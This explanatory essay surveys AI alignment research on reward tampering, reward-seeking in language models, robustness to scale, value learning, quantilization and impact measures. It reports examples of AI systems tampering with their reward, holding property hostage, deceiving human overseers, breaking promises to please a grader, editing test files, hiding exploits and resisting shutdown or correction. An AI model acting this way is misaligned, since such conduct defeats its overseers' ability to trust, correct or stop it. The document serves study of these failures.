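Corruption of the reward signal happens after the reward function has computed the reward. Everitt and Hutter imagined an automated system administrator that finds a variable in memory that matches its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then begins encrypting the whole system with a secret key so that nobody can lower the value again. Altering the reward function itself has a more lasting effect. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update, with a reward function that always gives the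 maximum reward.

The agent's own workings can also change, including how it turns a utility function into a policy. This might happen by accident, for instance while the agent is rewriting its code to become more capable. An agent that doesn't consider this possible won't guard against it. Everitt and Hutter thought such accidents were often much worse than damage to a sensor or motor. A robot with a broken arm usually leaves the world about as it would have been without the robot, but one with a corrupted utility function may work against its original goal.

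Having a person give the rewards instead doesn't solve the problem. In one of the paper's stories, a household robot's owner has a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends rewards through an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. A milder form of deception had already happened in an experiment, where an agent that was supposed to grab an object placed its hand so that a human would think it was holding the object.

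### A robot in the shower

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had treated all of these as forms of reward corruption. In one of its examples, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, and the robot learns that it gets the maximum reward whenever it stands there.

Suppose the robot has ten minutes. For each minute of cleaning, the received reward and the reward its designers intended are both 0.7. Walking to the shower takes two minutes and earns nothing. Each minute in the shower gives a received reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. Cleaning for all ten minutes therefore gives a total of 7 on both measures, while going to the shower gives a received total of 8 and an intended total of 0.

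The shower becomes more attractive the longer the robot has. With six minutes, cleaning earns 4.2 and the shower 4, so the robot cleans. With seven, it chooses the shower, which earns 5 compared with 4.9 for cleaning. A more short-sighted robot would therefore be safer but worse at any task that needs planning.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, the robot can't solve this problem by treating the received reward as evidence about the intended one and distrusting the reward from showers. For every world in which the shower's reward is false, there is another with the same received rewards in which the shower's reward is genuine and the reward for, say, baking cakes is false. The robot can't tell these worlds apart. Whatever policy it follows, its worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

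They found that stronger assumptions helped less than they had hoped. They constructed cases in which only two states give false rewards, the agent can move freely between states, and many states are good. Even there, an agent that tries to maximise the intended reward can do terribly, because it may settle on a corrupt state that looks like the best one. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average loss approaches 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1.

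### Judging plans by the present reward function

To fix the shower problem, Everitt and Hutter change what the agent maximises. The agent imagines what each plan would lead to and scores the result with its current reward function, instead of predicting the rewards it will receive. They called this *simulation optimization*. Under the robot's current reward function, standing in the shower scores 0 and cleaning scores 7. The change also removes the incentive to forge an update, because the robot uses its current function to score what it would do after installing the update.

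This requires an agent with an explicit model of the world, which many successful learning systems lacked. It also doesn't help with a corrupted sensor. If the robot considers covering its lens, its model predicts pictures without dirt, and its current reward function scores them highly.

The designers also have to decide whether the agent should take into account that its utility function might change. If it does, it will guard the function against hackers, but it may also resist its designers when they try to correct a mistake. If it doesn't, it will accept corrections, but it will be vulnerable to hackers and may build helper machines that the corrections don't reach. Some algorithms already differed in this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments that Everitt helped to create, includes one in which drinking whisky makes the agent's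 later moves mostly random. An algorithm that learned from its actual behaviour, including its mistakes, learned to avoid the whisky.

### Learning about reward from elsewhere

To deal with bad specifications and corrupted sensors, Everitt and Hutter added a *reward predictor*, a component that keeps learning what people want from their feedback and sets rewards accordingly. If the robot covers its lens, its owner can tell the predictor that the floor is dirty, and the predictor will stop rewarding such pictures. But the robot now has a reason to corrupt the data the predictor learns from. In the paper's example, a city lets an AI system run its water, traffic and public funding, and residents submit their preferences through a website. The system discovers that it can submit preferences too, and soon uses the website to approve everything it does.

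The main defence is *decoupled* data, which is information about the reward in situations other than the one the agent is in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the reward for being in the shower only while it is there, where its sensor is broken. If it can also learn about that reward while in the kitchen, it can compare the two sources.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the difference with two states, each worth either 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent receives 0 in state A and 1 in state B. The true values could be 0 and 1, both 0 if B is corrupt, or both 1 if A is corrupt. An agent with decoupled data might get the same report in both states, that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. Both states would have to be corrupt for this report to be false, so it must be true.

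More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent that can observe a state's reward from more than 2q states can learn its true value by majority vote. If three might be corrupt, seven are enough, since at least four must be right. A single state that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory, is also enough. Decoupled data can come from watching an expert, whose choice of one action over another is evidence about where each leads. It can also come from stories, or from people who carefully evaluate a situation away from where it happened.

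This doesn't remove every reason to corrupt the data. In one example from Everitt and Hutter, the true reward is always below one half, but the agent can keep feeding the predictor entries that give its current situation a reward of 1. If the predictor relies on the most recent entry, corrupting the data earns more than twice as much as behaving honestly. Everitt and Hutter compared three possible remedies, each a different way of scoring a plan.

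| The agent scores a plan with the predictor | Effect on the incentive to corrupt data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| As it is now | Removes it if the agent ignores future changes to its goals | The agent may keep abandoning its plans as the predictor learns |
| As it will be after learning from the plan's results | Removes it only with extra safeguards | The safeguards are hard to compute |
| As it would be if the agent had followed a fixed default policy | Removes it | The default policy may not produce useful data |

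If an agent scores plans with the current predictor, it might steal even though it knows people object, because the predictor hasn't learned this yet. If it uses the predictor's future scores instead, it can foresee the objection and avoid stealing, but it can also foresee the benefit of giving the predictor false information.

One safeguard against lying uses the fact that a Bayesian reasoner can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. If it thinks a claim is 1 per cent likely, it must expect its belief after seeing more evidence to average 1 per cent. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 per cent chance to "everything deserves the maximum reward", and the agent expects some plan to raise this to 90 per cent. The agent should reject the plan as manipulative. Everitt and Hutter warned that in some cases no plan would pass this test.

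None of these methods stops an agent that accidentally corrupts the data and then learns from the corrupted data to do it again. Everitt and Hutter relied on decoupled data to prevent this, though they admitted that a sufficiently corrupting action could overwrite that too. They described the best combinations as having "seemingly manageable misalignment problems".

### Readers' objections

The reader who had criticised the definition hesitated to call any of these designs aligned. In their view, decoupled data doesn't solve the problem of induction, which here means predicting the reward in new situations. An agent can learn everything people want in ordinary life, and hear stories about situations it has never seen, and still be wrong about the ones nobody thought to mention. The result about majority votes is still correct, but it assumes that the agent can observe every state's reward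 from enough places. That assumption is less likely to hold in unfamiliar situations, and so are Kosoy's assumptions about the advisor.

The reader next criticized the fixed default policy. If the agent did nothing, which is the obvious choice of default, programmers who expected it to work would be confused and try to repair it. The agent would then infer what people want from how they behave around a broken machine. Everitt and Hutter had suggested a random or knowledge-seeking policy, which would at least produce more varied data, but programmers would probably try to repair an agent that behaved randomly too.

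The reader also doubted that an agent would keep to the sensors its designers gave it. Everitt and Hutter had argued that an agent wouldn't build new sensors to bypass the original ones if it chose only among policies that used its original sensors and actions. The reader thought the agent could use its original actions to build new sensors, then pass what they detected back through the original sensors in a form that also earned a high reward. Everitt thanked the reader and promised to update the draft.

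### From theory to language models

Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues, made learned reward functions the centre of a research programme at DeepMind. In 2019, Everitt and Hutter replaced their own paper with *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) reviewed the arguments that a generally intelligent reinforcement learner such as AIXI would seek unlimited power, including over people, to control its own reward.

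All this work on incentives concerns agents that try to maximise reward. But an agent that learned from rewards may not be trying to get them. It may have learned to do the task its designers intended, and as long as the reward matches their intention, its behaviour will look the same as a reward maximiser's.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found a way to tell the two apart in language models. They change what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is the full paper, and they published a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, in July 2026.

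Telling a model what the grader wants is unreliable, because models sometimes recognise this as a test. The researchers instead trained each model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of the model read that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while a second copy read the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used a given style to see whose preference the model followed. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing and adopted the style to please them.

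They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The coding tests used three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The increase was clear on short programming problems and weaker or uncertain on some of the other tasks.

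Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
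| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. In one run, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise without telling the user. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

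In Everitt and Hutter's terms, breaking a promise to please a grader is closer to a badly specified reward. It isn't tampering, because the model doesn't alter the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that came closer to tampering. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on programming tasks, and they had learned to edit the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. None of the invented documents mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than how to edit them.

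The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Differences between the invented documents could have made the grader seem more or less important than it was, but they can't explain why the gap grew, because the documents were the same for every version of the model. The method also has a known limitation. When the researchers trained a model to please users, it still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which they attributed to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader.

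Models don't always reveal that they are thinking about a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model for auditors to practise on that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so.

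A model's reason for wanting the grader's approval also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that their risks differ. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both would follow the grader in these experiments, but the second might later make the treacherous turn that Slepnev warned about.

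## Round two's other winners

The four remaining prizes went to Scott Garrabrant ($4,000), Stuart Armstrong ($3,000), Vanessa Kosoy ($2,000) and Alex Zhu ($1,000). Everitt and Hutter wrote about how an agent's reward can go wrong, while these four mostly wrote about what happens when an agent becomes more capable, or when the people it serves don't know what they want.

### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant won for all four posts he entered. In *Robustness to Scale*, he argued that an AI system's design should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capabilities change. A design may be safe at the level of ability its author had in mind but dangerous if the system is stronger, weaker or more uneven.

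A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggested imagining that the system gets the highest possible score on whatever it is optimising. The cleaning robot fails this test because it would cover its lens. Designs that rely on restrictions can fail too. Suppose the designers reward a robot for charging its battery and put the only socket in a room they want it to patrol. A cleverer robot may find another socket.

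Scaling down is a less obvious danger. Garrabrant imagined a system that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. With perfect predictions it would be safe, but a weaker version makes mistakes, and the mistakes multiply if the design chains many predicted people together. In a chain of 20 predictions that are each right 95 per cent of the time, all 20 are right only 36 per cent of the time. Garrabrant wanted the weaker version to fail harmlessly, even if it couldn't do its job, instead of ending up with what looks like a random goal.

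He also wanted designs to be robust to relative scale, meaning they shouldn't depend on two parts of a system being equally capable. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws, a much stronger suggester will find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues' medical model probably did something like this to its weaker judge.

Garrabrant thought AI was near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, so large differences in capability could appear quickly and people would have to deal with the scaled-up versions. If capabilities rise slowly, developers can test each version and replace a design before the system outgrows it. This is harder if capabilities jump, or if one part of a system improves much faster than the rest. He admitted robustness to scale was very difficult, and people might have to rely on designs without it and avoid pushing them too far. He mainly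 wanted people to realise they were relying on such designs.

Other people adopted the terms. In later comments on the post, one reader reported using them "all the time", and another said they routinely asked how well any proposal would survive scaling up. A third approved of the idea but had known it before the post, and wasn't sure whether anyone had learned it there. A 2022 post is titled "Robustness to Scaling Down: More Important Than I Thought", and one from 2023 is about whether the safety of powerful systems needs to hold up against adversaries at all. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran experiments on relative scale in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones in games such as debates. The overseers succeeded less often as the capability gap widened.

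### Garrabrant's other posts

Because nobody in 2018 had a superintelligent system to experiment on, *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI* compares the available substitutes: current machine learning systems, individual humans, groups of people and abstract models. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Researchers can't observe an abstract model, such as Hutter's AIXI, and have to rely on proofs about some of its properties. Such a model may also need more computing power than the universe contains, and lessons from it may not carry over to real systems.

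Garrabrant nevertheless credited abstract models with two of the field's basic ideas: that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, and that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources. By 2026 researchers depended less on abstract models because they could study some ideas of this kind in language models, as Højmark and colleagues did with reward-seeking.

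*Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* criticises the common practice of asking forecasters when AGI will have a 50 per cent chance of having arrived, given that civilisation doesn't collapse first. In Garrabrant's example, a forecaster named Alice thinks that AGI and a nuclear war that wipes out humanity would each happen at a random time in the next 100 years, unless the other happened first and prevented it.

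People who ask this question usually want to know when AGI would arrive if there were no danger of war, and Alice's median for that is 50 years. Taken literally, the question covers only futures in which AGI comes before the war, and AGI tends to come early in those futures. The chance that it has arrived by a fraction x of the century is 2x − x², which reaches one half at about 29 years. Garrabrant gave 33 years as the median, but that is the mean.

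Garrabrant proposed that the forecaster draw a possible future at random. If it ends in war in year 40, for example, the forecaster draws again from futures in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by year 40, and repeats this until AGI arrives. For Alice, this gives 50 years. One reader pointed out that AGI and nuclear war might share causes, such as rapid technological progress, which would make it unclear what the procedure measured. The reader thought it would be simpler to ask what Alice would predict about AGI if she left everything else out of her model. That seems a better question for a survey, since few people could carry out the procedure in their heads.

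*Knowledge is Freedom*, the most abstract of the four posts, defines knowledge by what it allows an agent to do. An agent knows a fact if it can choose different policies depending on that fact. For example, someone who knows whether the sky is blue can follow the policy "push the red button if the sky is blue, otherwise push the green one".

By this definition, an agent with at least two possible actions can't know in advance what it will do. If it did, it could follow the policy "push green if I am going to push red, and otherwise push red", which contradicts itself. A stranger consequence is that an agent with only one possible action knows everything. One reader suggested requiring that an agent be able to demonstrate its knowledge by acting differently in different cases. Another asked why anyone would define knowledge in such a roundabout way. Garrabrant answered that he was confused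 about decision theory and hoped a new way of looking at it would help. He kept the central idea in his 2020 theory of Cartesian frames, which describes ways of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. In that theory, an agent can observe something if its options include responding differently to each possibility.

### Underdefined human values

Everitt and Hutter's definition of misalignment compares the agent's utility function with its designers'. Armstrong started from the problem that real people don't have utility functions. Their preferences conflict, and most people have no settled view about situations they have never imagined. Their answers can also depend on how a question is worded, so an AI system that learned values by asking questions could get different answers about the same choice. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose how to respond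 to a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble. Only 22 per cent did when the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die.

Armstrong's main post, "Resolving human values, completely and adequately", proposed a way to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a single reward function. He argued that earlier attempts had been too elegant. Some philosophers had covered every case by ignoring most of what people care about, for instance by counting only pleasure, while others had analysed a tiny part of the problem in great detail. Armstrong wanted a complete answer that only had to be adequate. It had to avoid outcomes the person would now consider disastrous, and give strongly held values a strong influence unless other values opposed them.

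His method first puts a person's preferences on a common scale, weights them and adds them up. If a smoker's wish for cigarettes has a weight of 6 and the wish to stay healthy a weight of 5, the system would help the smoker to smoke. The second step adjusts the weights using *meta-preferences*, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. If the smoker wishes not to want cigarettes, this might cut the weight of 6 to 3, and health would win. In the third step, some meta-preferences, such as a wish for simple or consistent values, can change the method itself. It is hard to see how the method could accommodate someone who objects to any outside procedure settling their values.

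The weights in this example are invented, and finding real ones is much of the difficulty. Armstrong had a proof that watching people isn't enough to determine the weights. In work with Sören Mindermann, he described behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a *planner*, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases or mistakes. If an observer knows neither, every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

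Suppose Maria eats cake every evening when she could have fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of cake to Maria | Value of fruit | How she chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes what she values most | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Takes what she values least | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever she values | Cake |

To help Maria, an AI system should buy cake if the first explanation is right and hide the cake if the second is. Watching her for another year wouldn't show which is right, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour. Asking her wouldn't either, unless the system assumes that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

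When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help either. Each explanation in the table needs little more than a description of Maria's behaviour and a short rule, so it is almost as simple as any explanation can be. The true one, with her actual tastes and particular weaknesses, is probably more complicated. Reversing both the values and the rule for choosing also turns an explanation into its opposite, and adds almost nothing to its length.

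People can work out what others want, and they largely agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann attributed this to shared assumptions about how people behave. An AI system would need the same kind of assumptions, and it couldn't get them from observation alone. Their result means that designers have to decide what counts as a mistake, but it doesn't make learning human values impossible.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's biases instead of having designers specify them. They used simulated people and still needed some initial assumptions. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the learned planner was less accurate than an exact one, and that loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far real behaviour can depart from the standard assumptions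 before a system draws wrong conclusions about the reward.

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong developed his own proposal, which was to look for preferences in the mental models people use when they compare outcomes. Developers of language models have mostly done without such a theory. They usually assume that raters are more likely to pick the answer they prefer, with some random error. This is the kind of assumption the theorem requires, but it is crude because people's mistakes aren't random. A reward model trained this way will treat a bias most raters share, such as a liking for flattery, as something people want.

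### Quantilization

Designers who can't be sure they have the right goal may not want an agent to pursue it as hard as possible. Quantilization, which Garrabrant had recommended for extremal failures, limits how hard the agent pursues the goal. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, described the method in 2016. The designers choose a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions people would take. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

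Whatever the designers have forgotten to include in the goal, this rule guarantees that

expected cost of the agent's action ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of a trusted action

The guarantee applies to any measure of harm that is never negative. It holds because an action with probability p in the trusted distribution has probability at most p/q after the selection.

Suppose that people who clean a room do serious damage once in 10,000 times, causing 1,000 units of harm. Their expected harm is 0.1 units. With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the best tenth of the ways people clean, so it does serious damage at most once in 1,000 times, and its expected harm is at most 1 unit. It reaches this limit only if every harmful action ranks in the best tenth. An agent that always took the top-ranked action might do the damage every time, causing 1,000 units of harm each time. If people's cleaning scores are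 spread evenly between 0 and 100, people average 50 and the quantilizer averages 95, only 5 points below the best possible score.

Most agents make a long series of choices, and the guarantee can then break down. If the agent cleans ten rooms and the damage in each is separate, the damage adds up. People's expected total is 1 and the agent's is at most 10, still no more than ten times as much. But the damage may not be separate. If people use a certain cleaning method one time in ten, and it is harmless unless used in all ten rooms, people choosing independently would cause harm once in ten billion attempts, but an agent that quantilizes room by room will cause it every time if the method ranks in the best tenth for each room.

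Kosoy, who had won in the first round for her work on regret bounds, addressed sequences of choices in "Quantilal control for finite MDPs" (Markov decision processes). She replaced the unspecified cost with an unknown penalty in the reward function. Penalties then add up over time as rewards do, and what matters is how much more often the agent enters a penalized state than a trusted policy would. This setup covers harm from a combination of choices only if the states record the combination, for example by counting how many rooms the agent has cleaned with the risky method.

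She proved that the best policy of this kind needs to consider only the present state, and that it can stay the same over time if the agent discounts later rewards at a constant rate. She also gave an algorithm for approximating it well in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Mowshowitz and Slepnev thought quantilization might reduce the drawbacks of extreme optimisation and were glad to see "a rigorous treatment of it". When MIRI's newsletter reported the prize, it also listed a follow-up on computing the policy exactly.

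In 2019, Ryan Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, including a pinball game, and it did better than imitating demonstrations or maximising the reward. He warned that quantilization's guarantee helps when the proxy reward overestimates performance, but that imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee when the proxy underestimates it.

Few developers of language models use quantilization by name, but best-of-n selection has a very similar guarantee. Picking the best of ten answers makes any answer at most ten times as likely, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the original model. The guarantee is almost worthless with 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues used. The usual penalty for drifting from a starting model is weaker in another way, because it limits only the average change and a few rare actions can still become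 far more likely.

The trusted distribution is also a problem if it comes from a model trained to imitate people. Michael Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a model must assign some probability to strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so an advanced agent could stay close to its predictions and still do things no trusted person would do. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues found that small changes in an agent's choices can greatly change the situations it reaches. They got better results when they penalised differences in situations, which is close to the comparison in Kosoy's post, than when they penalised differences in choices.

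### Zhu on approval and philosophical competence

Zhu published four posts together at the end of the round, arguing that an AI system could sincerely try to help people and still lead them into disaster.

The post *Reframing misaligned AGI’s* compares a system trained on human approval to a personal assistant. The assistant wants to help, but it has no innate sense of pain, empathy or love and learned everything it knows from Wikipedia. It could also easily overpower its employer. However carefully the employer explained a task, the assistant might carry it out in a way that seemed sensible to it but catastrophic to anyone else. Zhu thought it would be wise not to hire such an assistant.

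One reader objected that this assistant is merely ignorant, so making it smarter would solve the problem, whereas a system with bad goals would keep them however well it understood people. Zhu agreed that a system with the right values would eventually behave well once it was smart enough, but expected problems before then. In Garrabrant's terms, such a design isn't robust to scaling down. Christiano used a narrower definition of alignment, under which a system that was trying to do what its operator wanted was aligned even if it misunderstood what that was.

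In another post, Zhu used a story to argue that corrigibility isn't enough. An AI system that is corrigible throughout saves humanity from destroying itself, then offers people a series of improvements to their lives, and they approve every one. In the end nearly everyone has moved into a virtual world and chosen permanent bliss. A philosopher left behind on Earth asks about suffering wild animals, and learns that the others would probably have wanted to help but never got round to thinking about it.

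In *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*, Zhu imagined a button that makes one person a quadrillion times more powerful. He guessed that fewer than 100 people alive would then have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe. He thought the rest lacked "metaphilosophical competence", roughly the ability to reach true beliefs and avoid irreversible mistakes while still uncertain about deep questions. They might fall into an "epistemic pit", a wrong conclusion that they would abandon only after an enormous time, or never. A powerful religious leader, for instance, might keep the whole world religious forever.

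A reader replied that more than 1 per cent of people would use the power to let the world go on debating much as it does now, and so would be safe to empower. This is a strong objection to Zhu's number, since such people would only have to keep leaving existing institutions alone. Zhu was not confident in his estimate. He thought the underlying disagreement mattered more, because people who think many humans would pass the test have more reason to trust AI systems that learn from humans.

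His other winning post, *My take on agent foundations*, explains why he valued MIRI's mathematical work even though he didn't expect anyone to build a safe AI system out of its algorithms. He thought the work could provide exact definitions of good reasoning that developers could check a system against, even one made of neural networks that nobody could read. His example was logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The theory treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no trader can make unlimited profits from them. This rules out a system that stays in an epistemic pit forever, because a trader could keep profiting by betting against its error.

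One reader thought this gave too much weight to checking, and argued that someone trying to build a space rocket without calculus needs calculus mainly to understand what they are doing, and only secondarily to verify the parts. Another pointed out that metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophy works, whereas Zhu was mostly describing rationality and skill at philosophy. Zhu accepted that the term was confusing. In July 2018 he published another account of MIRI's work, describing it as an attempt to formalise "zero-shot reasoning", reasoning that has to be right without any practice.

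Later writers shared the concern, but few researchers worked on it. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) reports what four people had said about it in private. One expected a well-behaved AI system to hand philosophical questions over to uploaded humans, and another had a solution but no time to write it up. The third kept the subject in mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it was neglected but was personally better suited to a different problem. Carlsmith's long series on solving alignment includes an essay on the topic, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

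*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) argues that the two aims can work against each other. Developers may train a system to be certain that it should follow human values, but a good philosopher would doubt that. The system might then learn to avoid reasoning that raises such doubts, or to keep its doubts to itself.

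## Alexander Turner's work on side effects in rounds three and four

Alexander Turner won $2,500 in July 2018 for two posts about side effects and $7,500 in January 2019 for a different approach to the same problem. He was a student during round three and worked on the first approach in his spare time.

Turner's starting example was an agent that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward depends only on the box. As with the cleaning robot, the designers can't list everything the agent might damage. Turner therefore wanted an *impact measure*, a rule that scores how much an agent changes the world, so that designers can subtract the score from its reward. Quantilization limits how hard an agent pursues its goal, whereas an impact measure limits what it may disturb along the way, so that even an agent with the wrong goal would do only a little harm.

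Counting every change doesn't work. For example, a measure based on how far particles move scores saving a vase and breaking one alike. An agent rewarded for saving a vase could also collect the reward and then smash the vase, to return the world to what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Turner called this *offsetting*. In a worse case, an agent could cure cancer and then kill as many people as it had saved.

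### Whitelisting

Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, first proposed *whitelisting*, which permits a few kinds of change and penalises all others. The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one might be, such as 0.5 for a chair, 0.3 for a phone and 0.2 for a computer. When its actions shift probability from one class to another, it receives a penalty proportional to the amount shifted, unless that change is on the list. Designers could build the list by showing the agent videos of acceptable changes. Each listed change is permitted in one direction only, so an agent that may turn dirty floors into clean ones may not do the reverse.

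If the designers forget to include a harmless change in a list of allowed changes, the agent misses an opportunity but does no damage, whereas any omission from a list of forbidden changes risks damage.

Turner tested whitelisting in 100 small random grids, where agents earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent broke none at moderate levels of sensor noise, though it failed to finish as many as 10 of the grids when the noise was worst. The test left out much of the difficulty because the simulation gave the agent the approximate identity of each object.

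Turner acknowledged weaknesses in the method. An agent could wipe a hard drive with a magnet without penalty, because the drive would still be a hard drive. If it came to represent a floor as a set of tiles, it could pull the floor apart without changing any object. He was most worried about *clinginess*, which he called "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures".

### Clinginess and the cost of curing it

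An agent is clingy if its impact measure gives it a reason to stop people from changing things. If the measure penalizes the agent equally for a broken vase no matter who breaks it, the agent has a reason to lock the vase away or restrain anyone who might touch it. In a comment under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last announcement, Turner said he wrote his second post because Abram had called clinginess the most damning failure of whitelisting.

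To avoid clinginess, the agent has to work out which changes it is responsible for. It could compare the results of its plan with what would have happened if it had done nothing, and be penalized only for the difference. But people react to what the agent does, so it would be penalized for their reactions too. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner tried letting the people in the do-nothing simulation behave as if they had seen the agent act, so that their choices would appear in both cases and cancel out. This fails if the agent pushes a vase within someone's reach and the person breaks it. The vase is still out of reach in the do-nothing simulation, so the person can't break it there, and the agent is penalized for the person's decision.

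His final version makes the comparison one step at a time. At each step, the agent simulates the plan up to and including its next action, and again without that action. It is penalized for effects that appear only in the first simulation and that also occur when it carries out the whole plan. Because of the last condition, an agent that plans to push a vase off a table and catch it is not penalized for breaking the vase, which would happen only if it stopped halfway.

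Turner assumed that the agent can predict everything perfectly and identify every other agent around it. Even then, an agent that isn't penalized for what people do can get them to do the damage, for example by threatening them. Turner saw a trade-off between penalizing the agent for everything, which gives it a reason to take away people's freedom, and not penalizing it for people's choices, which is safe only if nobody can manipulate or coerce them. He couldn't find a neutral way to distinguish someone who breaks a vase at gunpoint from someone who breaks it "for some reason" after the agent has acted.

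One commenter pointed out that delayed damage could also go unpenalized. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it a few steps later, the vase is already on the belt in both simulations by the time it breaks, so the agent is not penalized for the breakage. Turner agreed that this was true of the post as written, but said he had meant both simulations to continue after the action. It is hard to see how that would penalize the agent for using the belt without also penalizing it when a person breaks a vase it has moved.

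### Attainable utility preservation

Turner then concluded that it was a mistake to think about effects on the world at all. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Turning the planet into paperclips has an enormous impact because it leaves nothing for any other purpose, while making one paperclip hardly affects what else anyone can do. Gaining power also counts as impact, because it makes nearly every goal easier to reach. He called the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP.

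The attainable utility of a goal is how well the agent could do if it began pursuing that goal now. Turner compared it to the money a person could make in the next year by trying their hardest, as opposed to the money they already have. In the original construction, the agent considers every utility function u that a computer could calculate, with values from 0 to 1, and the penalty for an action is

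penalty = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × | Q_u(no action) − Q_u(action) |

Here Q_u is the attainable utility of u, and ℓ(u) is the length of a program that computes u, so simpler goals count for more. The agent measures Q_u after waiting until the end of its plan, so that the penalty includes slow effects. It then divides the penalty by N × ImpactUnit and subtracts the result from its own utility. ImpactUnit is the penalty for a tiny reference action, making one paperclip, and N is the number of such units the designers allow. Since utility can't exceed 1, an action with a scaled penalty above 1 would be worse for the agent than doing nothing, so the agent never takes one.

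Turner proved that an agent can't change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue some other goal. One reader found the proof unclear but said that such a goal was easy to construct directly.

An example by TurnTrout shows why the penalty counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses. An agent is 95 per cent sure that a person is about to switch it off, and it could disable the switch. There are three goals, each worth 1 if the agent is in a particular square and 0 if it is off. Disabling the switch therefore raises each goal's attainable utility by 0.95, so the average penalty is 0.95. With N = 1 and an ImpactUnit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, and the agent leaves the switch alone. If only losses counted, disabling the switch would carry no penalty.

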